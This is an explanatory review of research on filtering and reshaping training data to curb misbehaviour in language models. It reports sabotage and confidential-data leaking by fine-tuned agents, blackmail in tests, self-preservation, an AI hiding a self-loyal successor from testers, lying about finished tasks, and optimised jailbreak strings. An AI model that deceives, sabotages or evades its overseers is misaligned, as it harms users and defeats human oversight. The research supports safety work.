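Most of these filters look for sex, slurs or rudeness. Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, proposed filtering for conduct such as deception and power-seeking. An existing language model would score each text from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be deceptive. Texts with high scores would be removed, and the model would rewrite those with middling scores to make them more honest. Clarke wrote the proposal as a final project for an AI safety course and included example code that could score, remove and rewrite text. Clarke did not train a model on the result, so it is unknown whether the method makes a model more honest.

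The survey *AI Deception* (2025) says that filtering and similar changes to pretraining are often too expensive at scale. But Clarke estimates that running a cheap commercial model over 500 billion tokens would have cost about $187,500, or 4.3 per cent of the cost of training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. A cheap model might not filter well enough, and Clarke concedes that removing all deceptive language could leave a model trained on the filtered text worse at detecting deception.

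Rewriting avoids some of that loss but causes other problems. In the story about Linda and David, an honest version of David would tell Linda that he wants the job too. The story would still be good, but a model could no longer learn from it how a lukewarm reference works. If the rewriting model did the same to a trial transcript, the new text would misstate what the witness said.

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, suggests filtering repeatedly. Developers would train a model on the corpus, have it score every document against a written set of principles, remove the documents that do badly, and train a new model on what is left. The new model would then filter the corpus again. If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, the share left after n rounds is

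(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the example of 500 billion tokens, a second round that again caught 90 per cent would cut the unwanted text from 1 billion tokens to 0.1 billion. It would also remove another 14 billion harmless tokens. But the second round may catch a smaller share. If a document got through the first round because its lies look like ordinary sentences, the next model could miss it for the same reason. Young expects diminishing returns, but points out that a first round catching 80 per cent and a second catching half of the rest would still remove 90 per cent in total.

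Young proves that the process must eventually stop, since it only ever removes documents from a finite collection. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the process would also stop if it had removed everything. A second theorem says that the share of useful documents lost is at most

share of harmful documents removed × (documents both useful and harmful ÷ all useful documents).

This limit holds only if the filter never removes a harmless document, and removes documents that are both useful and harmful at no higher a rate than other harmful ones. In the worked example, no text is both harmless and unwanted, so the theorem would predict no loss, but the classifier removed 14.7 billion tokens by mistake.

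Young has not run the experiment either, for lack of computing infrastructure. One uncertainty is whether a model trained on clean text would be a better or worse filter. Young expects openly harmful text to be unusual to such a model and therefore easy to spot, but admits that the filter could get worse if models need training on harmful text to recognise it. That worry is more serious for deceit than for gore, because most lies are written in a familiar style.

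Young also argues that people can check a corpus more easily than they can check a model, because they can read a sample of the documents. This helps them find slurs and instructions for violence. It helps less with lies, because people tend to assume that what they read is honest.

### Traits in strings of numbers

Reading the documents would not help at all with subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits the discovery to Cloud and colleagues in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student is then more likely to say cats when asked for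 its favourite animal. This is also how the violent tendencies that Hughes reported passed between models.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start out as the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several competing explanations. According to one, the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity much as steering does, and the student learns the same shift by imitating the teacher's output. The paper also followed the trait through several generations of models, each learning from the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

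*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that preferences for ravens or snails also passed to students when researchers trained all the parameters. Making the average first digit the same for both teachers did not stop the transfer.

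Clarke's plan to have a model rewrite deceptive text faces a similar difficulty. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". The researchers checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but student models trained on them still became fonder of dolphins. A deceitful model that rewrote a corpus to be more honest might likewise pass on some of its deceitfulness, at least to a closely related model trained on that corpus.

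Some hidden traits also pass between unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work by Draganov and colleagues, in which a bias passed between models from Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT families. They had removed specific mentions of the bias, and further filters did not reliably catch it even when set to look for it. The newer paper's fairly simple methods did find it, by turning words and sentences into lists of numbers and comparing them with those from a clean dataset. Statistical methods may therefore detect a trait that a reader would miss.

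### Removing only the harmful steps

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested a filter on harmful actions by AI agents. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software to do a job, in which some of the agent's steps were harmful. In one, an agent that was supposed to analyse students' work also slowed down an unrelated program on the same computer. Gemini then removed every harmful step from the records. Dixit fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on different versions of the data and put each copy in a simulated office, where it could leak confidential information.

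| Data used for fine-tuning | Runs in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public examples of software use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful, unedited | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on Gemini's harmless records produced more than half of the same increase, which means that much of it came from fine-tuning on this kind of material and not from the sabotage. The remaining nine percentage points did not appear with the harmless records, even though neither they nor the edited records contained harmful steps. But Gemini had written the edited ones as records of sabotage. Dixit suggests that this purpose left traces throughout the record, in the names of the tools or in the choice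 and order of steps, but did not test which.

The experiment used one model and a single version of the office scenario, and small changes in a scenario can change a model's behaviour a lot. The blackmail rate stayed below 3 per cent throughout, and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests. The result gives serious reason to worry about deleting only the worst lines of a document, but it is weaker evidence about removing the whole document, which is what most pretraining filters do.

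*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Predicting what data will do

A developer could try to predict what a whole dataset will do to a model, instead of asking whether each document looks bad. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions with over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will make a certain failure clearly more common. The researchers found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them multiple-choice questions.

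Leading models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to ask a model whether some data is safe. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. The score is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it did not.

Chen, Lee and colleagues reached 0.80 using two models and a simple formula. The first model searches the dataset and writes a short report on anything corrupting in it. The second uses the report to score how strongly the data pushes towards each kind of failure. The formula then combines these scores with how often each failure usually appears and how the target model behaved beforehand. It relied mostly on the highest score for any failure, whichever failure it was predicting. This is roughly what we would expect if bad data brings out a generally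 bad character, as in emergent misalignment.

They also used the forecasts to choose which examples to delete from a set of ordinary chatbot conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation. This gave the best multiple-choice results for all four models, though a plain classifier tied it on one. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes did about as well, and in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Better forecasts may eventually make better filters.

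### Does human writing hide traits too?

Models wrote the data in nearly all of these experiments on hidden traits, but a pretraining filter would mostly examine text written by people. The number experiments work best when the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and human authors don't share parameters with a language model. Harmless text written by a fraudster, such as a shopping list, is therefore unlikely to make a model fraudulent.

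The results that crossed between model families are harder to dismiss, since Gemini's records affected Llama and the two share no parameters. People also leave traces of their intentions in what they write. A con artist building trust may ask more questions and give more compliments than an honest stranger, and a filter that removed only the lie would leave those sentences in. The 90 harmless facts that led a model to call itself Hitler show that models can combine innocent details into a character. In that case, the connection between the details came from human text.

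Scale also matters. In the experiments, a few thousand examples all came from one biased source and pushed the model the same way. In pretraining, a liar's emails are mixed with text by millions of other people, which should weaken any hidden push. But dilution isn't always reliable. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026; unrelated to the plan for rewriting text) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful.

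Researchers could easily design a version of Dixit's experiment that uses human writing. They could take the letters of convicted fraudsters, delete every false statement, and fine-tune one copy of a model on what remained and another on honest letters about the same subjects. If the first copy lied more, filters that remove single sentences would be missing something in human writing too. Until someone tries this, the evidence for hidden traits gives more reason to be careful with machine-written training data than to distrust ordinary human text.

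## Filtering toxic and aggressive language

Developers have filtered rude and threatening language out of training text for years, partly because it is much easier to spot than a lie, so researchers have had time to compare similar models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. They usually measure toxicity, which means rude, hateful or threatening language as scored by an automatic classifier. The most common classifier, Perspective, was trained on online comments that people had labelled. It gives a text a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that the text is rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. These experiments provide direct evidence about verbal aggression but only indirect evidence about deceit.

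### Insults from ordinary openings

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each one in half and had five language models continue the first half 25 times each. OpenAI's GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87 per cent of the toxic openings and 50 per cent of the harmless ones. Some of the harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

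Half sounds alarming, but it is the chance of at least one failure in 25 tries. If every try carried the same risk p, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5,

which gives a p of about 2.7 per cent. That is still far too high for a product that writes millions of sentences a day.

Perspective flagged as toxic 4.3 per cent of the documents in the training corpus of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-2 produced toxic text from 48 per cent of the harmless openings, and Gehman and colleagues tried several remedies. Banning a list of swearwords lowered that share only to 43 per cent, while further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23 per cent. This suggested that the choice of training text mattered a great deal.

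### What a cleaner corpus costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested filtering from the start of pretraining. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public collections. For some versions of C4, one of the collections, they removed every document that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold, and for one version they removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it detected toxicity or answered questions. The table gives the percentage change from the unfiltered model.

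| Documents removed from C4 | Text left | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, and the losses look small by comparison, but detection fell much more on some tests than the average shows. The model's score fell only from 91.2 to 89.4 on a collection of offensive social media posts, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the latest round of a test made of messages designed to fool classifiers. A model that had read little abuse could still recognise plain abuse but had more trouble with disguised abuse. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up the difference.

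Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models may have answered questions worse simply because they had less text to learn from. But removing the least toxic 8 per cent improved the answers, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The kind of text removed probably matters too. In the Pile, the other collection, the books were more toxic than any other kind of text and also among the best written. When the team left the books out, toxic output fell by 6.2 per cent, detection by 1.3 per cent and question answering by 2.7 per cent.

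These models were expensive to train, so the team trained only one per setting, which means differences of a percentage point or less may be noise. They concluded that developers should use pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxicity and later methods to stop it from producing any.

### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this idea further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by deliberately adding toxic text to the training data. They expected the model to represent toxicity more distinctly as a result, which would make the toxicity easier to remove later.

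Their reasoning starts from a shortage of room. A model has to represent far more features, such as toxicity or being about cookery, than its internal activity has dimensions. The directions for different features therefore can't all be at right angles, and some of them overlap. If toxicity overlapped with cookery, steering the model away from insults would also disturb its recipes. Li and colleagues measure the overlap with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the directions are the same. Ignoring minus signs, the entanglement of a feature is its largest cosine with any other feature:

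entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

For example, three lines through one point on a sheet of paper are spread as widely as possible when they are 60 degrees apart, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The formula gives the same answer for N = 3 and M = 2.

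Li and colleagues first trained a tiny network with four dimensions on sequences from three simple random processes, which gave it 12 features to represent. The lower bound on entanglement for 12 features in four dimensions is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The network's features settled at about 0.8, well above the bound. When one process supplied less of the training data than the others, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped towards the level of the other features.

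They then trained language models with one billion parameters, each on the same amount of clean web text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent, and trained each version twice. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxicity. Their general knowledge scores on a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed, staying between 31.2 and 32.8 per cent.

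The team tested how accurately a simple classifier could detect toxicity from each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. With 25 per cent 4chan data, the average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, but more heads gave especially high accuracy. This helps because the team's steering method changes only the 30 heads with the highest accuracy.

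The next table compares the clean model with one whose training corpus was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Toxigen is a set of prompts about minorities and other groups. The last column shows the prediction loss on ordinary web text, and a rise means steering has damaged the model's general ability.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
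| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under medium steering, and it suffered less damage. This advantage is much clearer on Toxigen than on RealToxicityPrompts. At about equal damage, the 4chan model under medium steering scored 11.6 points better than the clean model under strong steering on Toxigen, but about one point worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The best scores, in the bottom row, came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model typically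 gives the correct next token only a little over half the probability it gave before.

As the share of 4chan data increased, steered toxicity fell until the share reached 10 per cent and then rose again, although it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that the first toxic documents do most to give toxicity a direction of its own, and later ones add little. Meanwhile the unsteered model keeps getting more toxic, at least up to a share of 20 per cent, so steering of a fixed strength has more toxicity to remove.

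The benefit also depended on the method used after pretraining. Preference training lowered the Toxigen score to 38.86 in the clean model and to 27.45 in the 10 per cent model. Fine-tuning on good examples, which many developers rely on, gave similar scores for the two models, 39.27 and 37.62.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters that a program had optimised to make the model comply. Under strong steering, the attack worked on the clean model 46 per cent of the time and on the 4chan model 38.5 per cent of the time. With only 200 requests, this gap could be due to chance. Without steering, the rates were 80 and 82 per cent, so training on 4chan data did not by itself protect the model.

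The experiment did not test an equal amount of polite forum chat for comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that the variety of 4chan's language may have helped with general knowledge, and it might have helped the other results a little too.

### Marking the bad sentences

A developer who wants a model to know about abuse without imitating it can leave the abuse in the corpus and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in a 3.3-billion-token corpus, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each. The model learned to predict the text together with its markers, so it learned what kind of text follows each one. When using the model, the team began each prompt with the "good" marker.

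The marked model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. The marked model did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tests. Korbak and colleagues ran the same comparison for leaking personal details and for badly formatted code. Across the three tasks, plain filtering came first or second at reducing the unwanted text, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of them.

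The markers worked better when the team used them throughout training than when it first trained a model in the ordinary way and introduced them only for the last half or the last tenth. This may explain why toxicity labels had helped so little in an earlier study by Gehman and colleagues, which used them only in a short round of extra training on whole documents. In that study, the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text fell only from 48 to 44 per cent.

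The models in Korbak and colleagues' experiment had only 124 million parameters, and none of them was safe from deliberate attack. The team used another language model to search for prompts that produced bad text, and after ten rounds it was still finding prompts that produced worse text. Marking bad text also leaves the model able to produce it, so anyone who can download the model can presumably start with the "bad" marker and get what the developer meant to avoid.

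### Rewriting, refusing and explaining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined marking with several other treatments in models of 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 with a language model and a smaller classifier, and cautiously kept the higher score. One language model they tried and rejected gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

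A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain what was harmful about them. One page offered a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, showing three victims. In the new version, a child asks about "a postcard from a long time ago" and a parent explains lynching and racism. The worst pages, with scores of 4 and 5, became conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and says why. The requests involved fraud, deception and disinformation as well as violence. The team then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson, which they called moral education.

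Finally, they inserted a warning marker at about 5 per cent of positions in harmful training text. When the finished model writes, a program has it draft several continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. The program discards the half in which the marker is most likely and continues from the most fluent of the rest.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included practice at refusing, and afterwards nearly all of them refused harmful requests. Differences between them appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on school maths problems. This harmless training eroded the refusals much faster in some models than in others. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

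| Pretraining text and method | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers used to choose drafts | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text fails to learn how to respond to it. But the difference is only five percentage points, and they report no repeat runs for this comparison. They were also very strict about what counted as safe, and a filter that removed only the worst pages might have done better. The filtered model scored 42.7 per cent on general tests and the unfiltered one 42.8 per cent, so filtering had not made the model less capable overall.

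Later steps in the table are harder to interpret as evidence about the corpus, because the refusals give the model direct practice at what the test measures and the last step changes how the model picks its words. The timing of the markers mattered, as it did for Korbak and colleagues. When the team introduced them only after pretraining, about 30 per cent of the requests succeeded.

### When to begin

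Five of the same researchers later asked whether a model should be trained on this material from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and other additions at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Before these additions, a model was trained only on safe pages.

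When the models generated text in the ordinary way, straight after pretraining, those that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20 per cent worked best. But when a program used the warning markers to choose between drafts, starting immediately was generally best. Starting at 20 or 60 per cent, however, gave much better protection against an attack with optimised strings like the one Li and colleagues used.

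Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may first need a general grasp of language, or it will learn shallow rules about harm that later training can easily remove. But it may need as much practice as possible with markers. Both ideas are guesses. Models that started later also read fewer of the additions, so timing and quantity changed together. Quantity alone would not explain, though, why starting in the middle often gave the best results.

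Sam and colleagues had no model trained on the unfiltered web, so the poor result for safe pages alone does not confirm the finding by Maini and colleagues. It shows that filtering was worse than filtering plus lessons about harm, but not whether filtering was worse than no filtering.

### Reading abuse and reading about it

Many of these researchers conclude that a model must know harm to avoid it. This claim covers several abilities, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. There is good evidence for recognition, since stricter filtering made the models of Longpre and colleagues steadily worse at detecting toxicity, especially when it was disguised. The evidence for control by steering is fairly good, at least on Toxigen. For refusing harmful requests, the main direct evidence is a single gap of five percentage points.

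Other evidence favors filtering. It did well in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, and the filtered models were harder to provoke than ordinary ones when another model searched for prompts that would do so. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions, but only when they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents.

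Rathi and Radford think toxicity may differ from medicine. A model trained without medical text can still recognize it by its unfamiliar words, but toxic language mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text. Filtered training data therefore includes the words but not their abusive use, and a model needs examples of both uses to tell them apart. If this is right, models need harmful examples to recognize only some kinds of harm.

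The claim is also vague about what "knowing" requires. Li and colleagues trained their models on abuse in the abusers' own words. Maini and colleagues replaced most of it with explanations, and their model resisted harmful requests better than one trained on the originals. Mendu and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they sorted web pages into those that promote a harm and those that discuss it. Training on discussions of abuse may be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Detecting disguised abuse probably requires some real examples, because an explanation written by a polite language model leaves out the phrasing that a detector has to recognise. Nobody has compared the two kinds of training data on the same test.

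*Alignment Pretraining* similarly interprets its results on text about AI as support for keeping some bad examples, but says developers may still need to filter out the most harmful ones.

### From insults to planned deceit

The largest models that researchers trained from scratch for these experiments on toxic and harmful text had 1.7 billion parameters, and it is hard to know what would change in a much larger one. The mathematics of entanglement gives one reason to expect toxic data to help larger models less. When there are far more features than dimensions, the lower bound on entanglement is close to 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. That is about 0.03 for a model with 1,024 dimensions, the width of the models Li and colleagues used, and 0.008 for one with 16,384. A larger model therefore has more room to represent toxicity separately from other features, and may do so without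 added 4chan data. This is only a possibility, since entanglement in the toy network stayed far above its lower bound.

Corpus size matters too. The best model in that experiment was trained on about 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If a developer filters its data until only 0.1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is abusive, the model will still be trained on 10 billion tokens of abuse, five times as much. Large developers can therefore filter heavily without much risk if a model needs a certain amount of harmful text to learn to recognise it, but not if harmful text has to make up a certain share of the corpus. The experiments so far don't show which is the case.

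Extending these findings from insults to deceit is a bigger step than extending them to larger models. Perspective would presumably give the shop agent's lie, "Your parcel has been shipped", a score close to 0. A polite blackmail letter might not score much higher. A filter that halves toxic output could therefore leave deceit unchanged, and none of these studies would have shown it. The tests of harmful requests are somewhat closer to measuring deceit, because some requests involve fraud. But they measure whether a model helps a user do harm, and a model that always refuses to write a phishing email might still lie to its user about having finished a task.

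Planned deceit also takes place over many steps. An agent might behave honestly for an hour, change one figure in a report and then answer questions about it consistently. Scoring each sentence separately would miss this, since almost every sentence would be true. The continuations tested in the toxicity studies were mostly a few dozen words long.

Some of this reasoning may still apply to deceit. Lies also use everyday words, so a model probably needs examples of both honest and dishonest uses to tell them apart. If filtering left a model unable to detect disguised abuse, it would probably also make it worse at detecting fraud, which is always disguised. If a propensity doesn't require precise knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, filtering should do as little to prevent lying as it did to prevent compliance with harmful requests.

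There is a little evidence from newer models on sycophancy, a trait closer to deceit. *Alignment Forecasting* mixed sycophantic examples into a set of ordinary conversations until they made up 10 per cent of it. Removing the examples forecast to be risky limited misalignment better than the other methods tested, while deleting half the data at random did not help. So a well-aimed filter can work on flattery, at least in fine-tuning, where the bad examples are few and recent. The result may not carry over to pretraining, where the data includes billions of pages by people who flatter each other.

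For deceit, marking and rewriting look more promising than removal, because they would keep the examples from which a model learns to recognise a lie. But someone has to know which sentences are lies before marking them, and automatic detectors did little better than chance on the arguments collected by Velutharambath and colleagues. A developer could start with text that later reveals which statements were false, such as accounts of fraud trials and exposed hoaxes, or detective novels, and put a marker before each false statement. A model trained this way would still see each lie but would also learn that it was false. A test of rude language cannot measure whether the model would then lie less to its users.

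## Filtering stories and discussion about AI that behaves badly

A corpus also contains text about AI, such as novels in which a computer turns on its makers, news reports of chatbots that lied in tests, and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Such text may affect a model differently from a scam email, because developers later tell the model that it is an AI. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, warned that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about AIs with bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals (TurnTrout, 2025, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*). This effect is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

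The effect could arise in the same way that Pangolin came to answer in German. If a model has been trained on claims that AIs scheme, and its prompt contains the words "You are an AI assistant", it may predict that the assistant will scheme.

Learning about human vice differs from learning about AI that behaves badly. A model can learn from the story of David's lukewarm reference how a person betrays a friend. If David were an AI, the model could also learn that AIs do this sort of thing. On the persona account, while the original story is evidence about ambitious colleagues, the AI version is direct evidence about the Assistant.

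Stories about humans can also affect how an AI behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on very short stories in which human helpers turn harmful after someone insults them. The Assistant then did the same. A filter that removed only text about AI would miss such stories. Other research had linked a model's self-preservation to a passage about HAL 9000, but a commenter under Turner's post thought the next most influential passage suggested that the model understood self-preservation even without the fiction.

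Anthropic has suggested that fiction about AI contributed to Claude's blackmail in tests. But Turner said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

### Four versions of the same corpus

*Alignment Pretraining*, which Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues released in January 2026, is the first controlled test of the idea in pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion or so during midtraining.

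The team used a blocklist to create the filtered corpus. It removed any document that contained certain terms, including the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies, and technical terms such as "large language model". The list also included "transformer", the name of the design behind most language models, so it presumably removed some pages about electrical equipment. It also removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "deceives".

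The blocklist flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the midtraining data. The team repeated other documents to keep the corpora the same size. They had designed the list to catch all 230 examples of hostile AI and similar beings in 529 documents they had labelled, and they accepted many false alarms. For example, the list removed a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course.

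The list caught technical documents, articles and essays, many of them about software, biology or the military. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of science fiction from that of this other writing.

The other two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus machine-written documents about AI, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one set of documents the AI behaves badly, and in the other it behaves well. The documents were written as research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

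### A choice about a successor

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad answer. In one question, an AI has to design the model that will replace it. It can make the new model share its developers' goals, though its own preferences may then be lost, or it can make the new model loyal to itself and hide this from the people who test it.

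Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook. For each article question, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses badly and about 2,800 in which it chooses well. They generated none for the textbook questions, to see whether the effect would carry over to them. Each model answered eight versions of every question, which varied the wording and the order of the answers. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad answer after being told they were an AI.

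| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary web text about AI leads a base model to predict that an AI will behave worse. The evidence from adding bad examples is weaker, because they raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others.

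The team trained only one model on each corpus. The margins of error they report, mostly one or two points, reflect differences between the eight versions of a question, and the results of a second training run might differ by more. That uncertainty matters little for a fall from 45 to 9 per cent but could matter a great deal for a rise of six points.

### Why adding did more than deleting

Adding about 5 billion tokens of good examples to the pretraining data lowered the rate far more than filtering about 46 billion tokens out of it.

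One possible reason is that filtering can reduce the number of bad examples without changing their proportion. Suppose a corpus has 100 passages in which an AI faces a serious temptation, and the AI gives in to it in 90 of them. Filtering out four-fifths of both the good and bad passages leaves 18 bad ones and 2 good ones, so 90 per cent are still bad. Adding 400 good passages instead leaves 90 bad ones out of 500, or 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Tice and colleagues did find that natural examples of well-behaved AI were rare, and their blocklist removed general discussion of AI along with portrayals of AI behaving badly.

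If the model's behavior depended only on the proportion of bad passages in its training data, such a filter would have had no effect. The filter did help, perhaps because a model that has read little about AI falls back on what it knows about people and institutions, which is less alarming. But such a model has also seen few examples of an AI turning down power. Many of the added documents describe the temptation and show how to respond to it, with an AI that considers the bad option, sees why it is tempting and rejects it.

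Filtering added little once the training data included good examples. On the article questions, a base model trained on filtered data with good examples chose badly 4 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for one trained with good examples but no filtering. After post-training, the rates were 7 and 9 per cent.

### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. The next table gives their results on the article questions when each was prompted to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". It also includes models that were trained on the added documents only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training after that. These late versions used about a tenth as many added tokens.

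| Added documents | When added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | – | 45% | 34% |
| None, filtered | – | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AI | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AI | Midtraining | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AI | Final billion tokens | 74% | 43% |
| Good AI | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AI | Midtraining | 6% | 14% |
| Good AI | Final billion tokens | 1% | 9% |

The benefit of the good examples lasted, but the benefit of filtering shrank to about six points. Documents added late in training changed the base models most, so developers can try the method on an existing model. Writing a billion tokens of these documents cost the team about $500, while training one of the models from scratch cost about $35,000.

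The model trained on text about bad AI throughout did better than the unfiltered one, at 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent bad behaviour clearly, which made that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Li and colleagues had offered much the same explanation for their models trained on 4chan. The explanation fits the late versions less well, since those models were also trained on plenty of text about bad AI and stayed worse than the unfiltered one.

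The 21 per cent model's rate of bad choices dropped sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of documents about bad AI in its training text had not changed. The team found no obvious mistake in the setup that would explain the drop. Because there was only one run, it is hard to say whether early training on documents about bad AI helps or whether this model turned out well by chance.

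Post-training made some of the good results worse. Without the line about being helpful, honest and harmless, the models given good examples chose badly 1 to 9 per cent of the time before post-training and 13 to 24 per cent after it. The team's explanation is that the safety examples in post-training taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the questions were about deceiving developers and seeking power.

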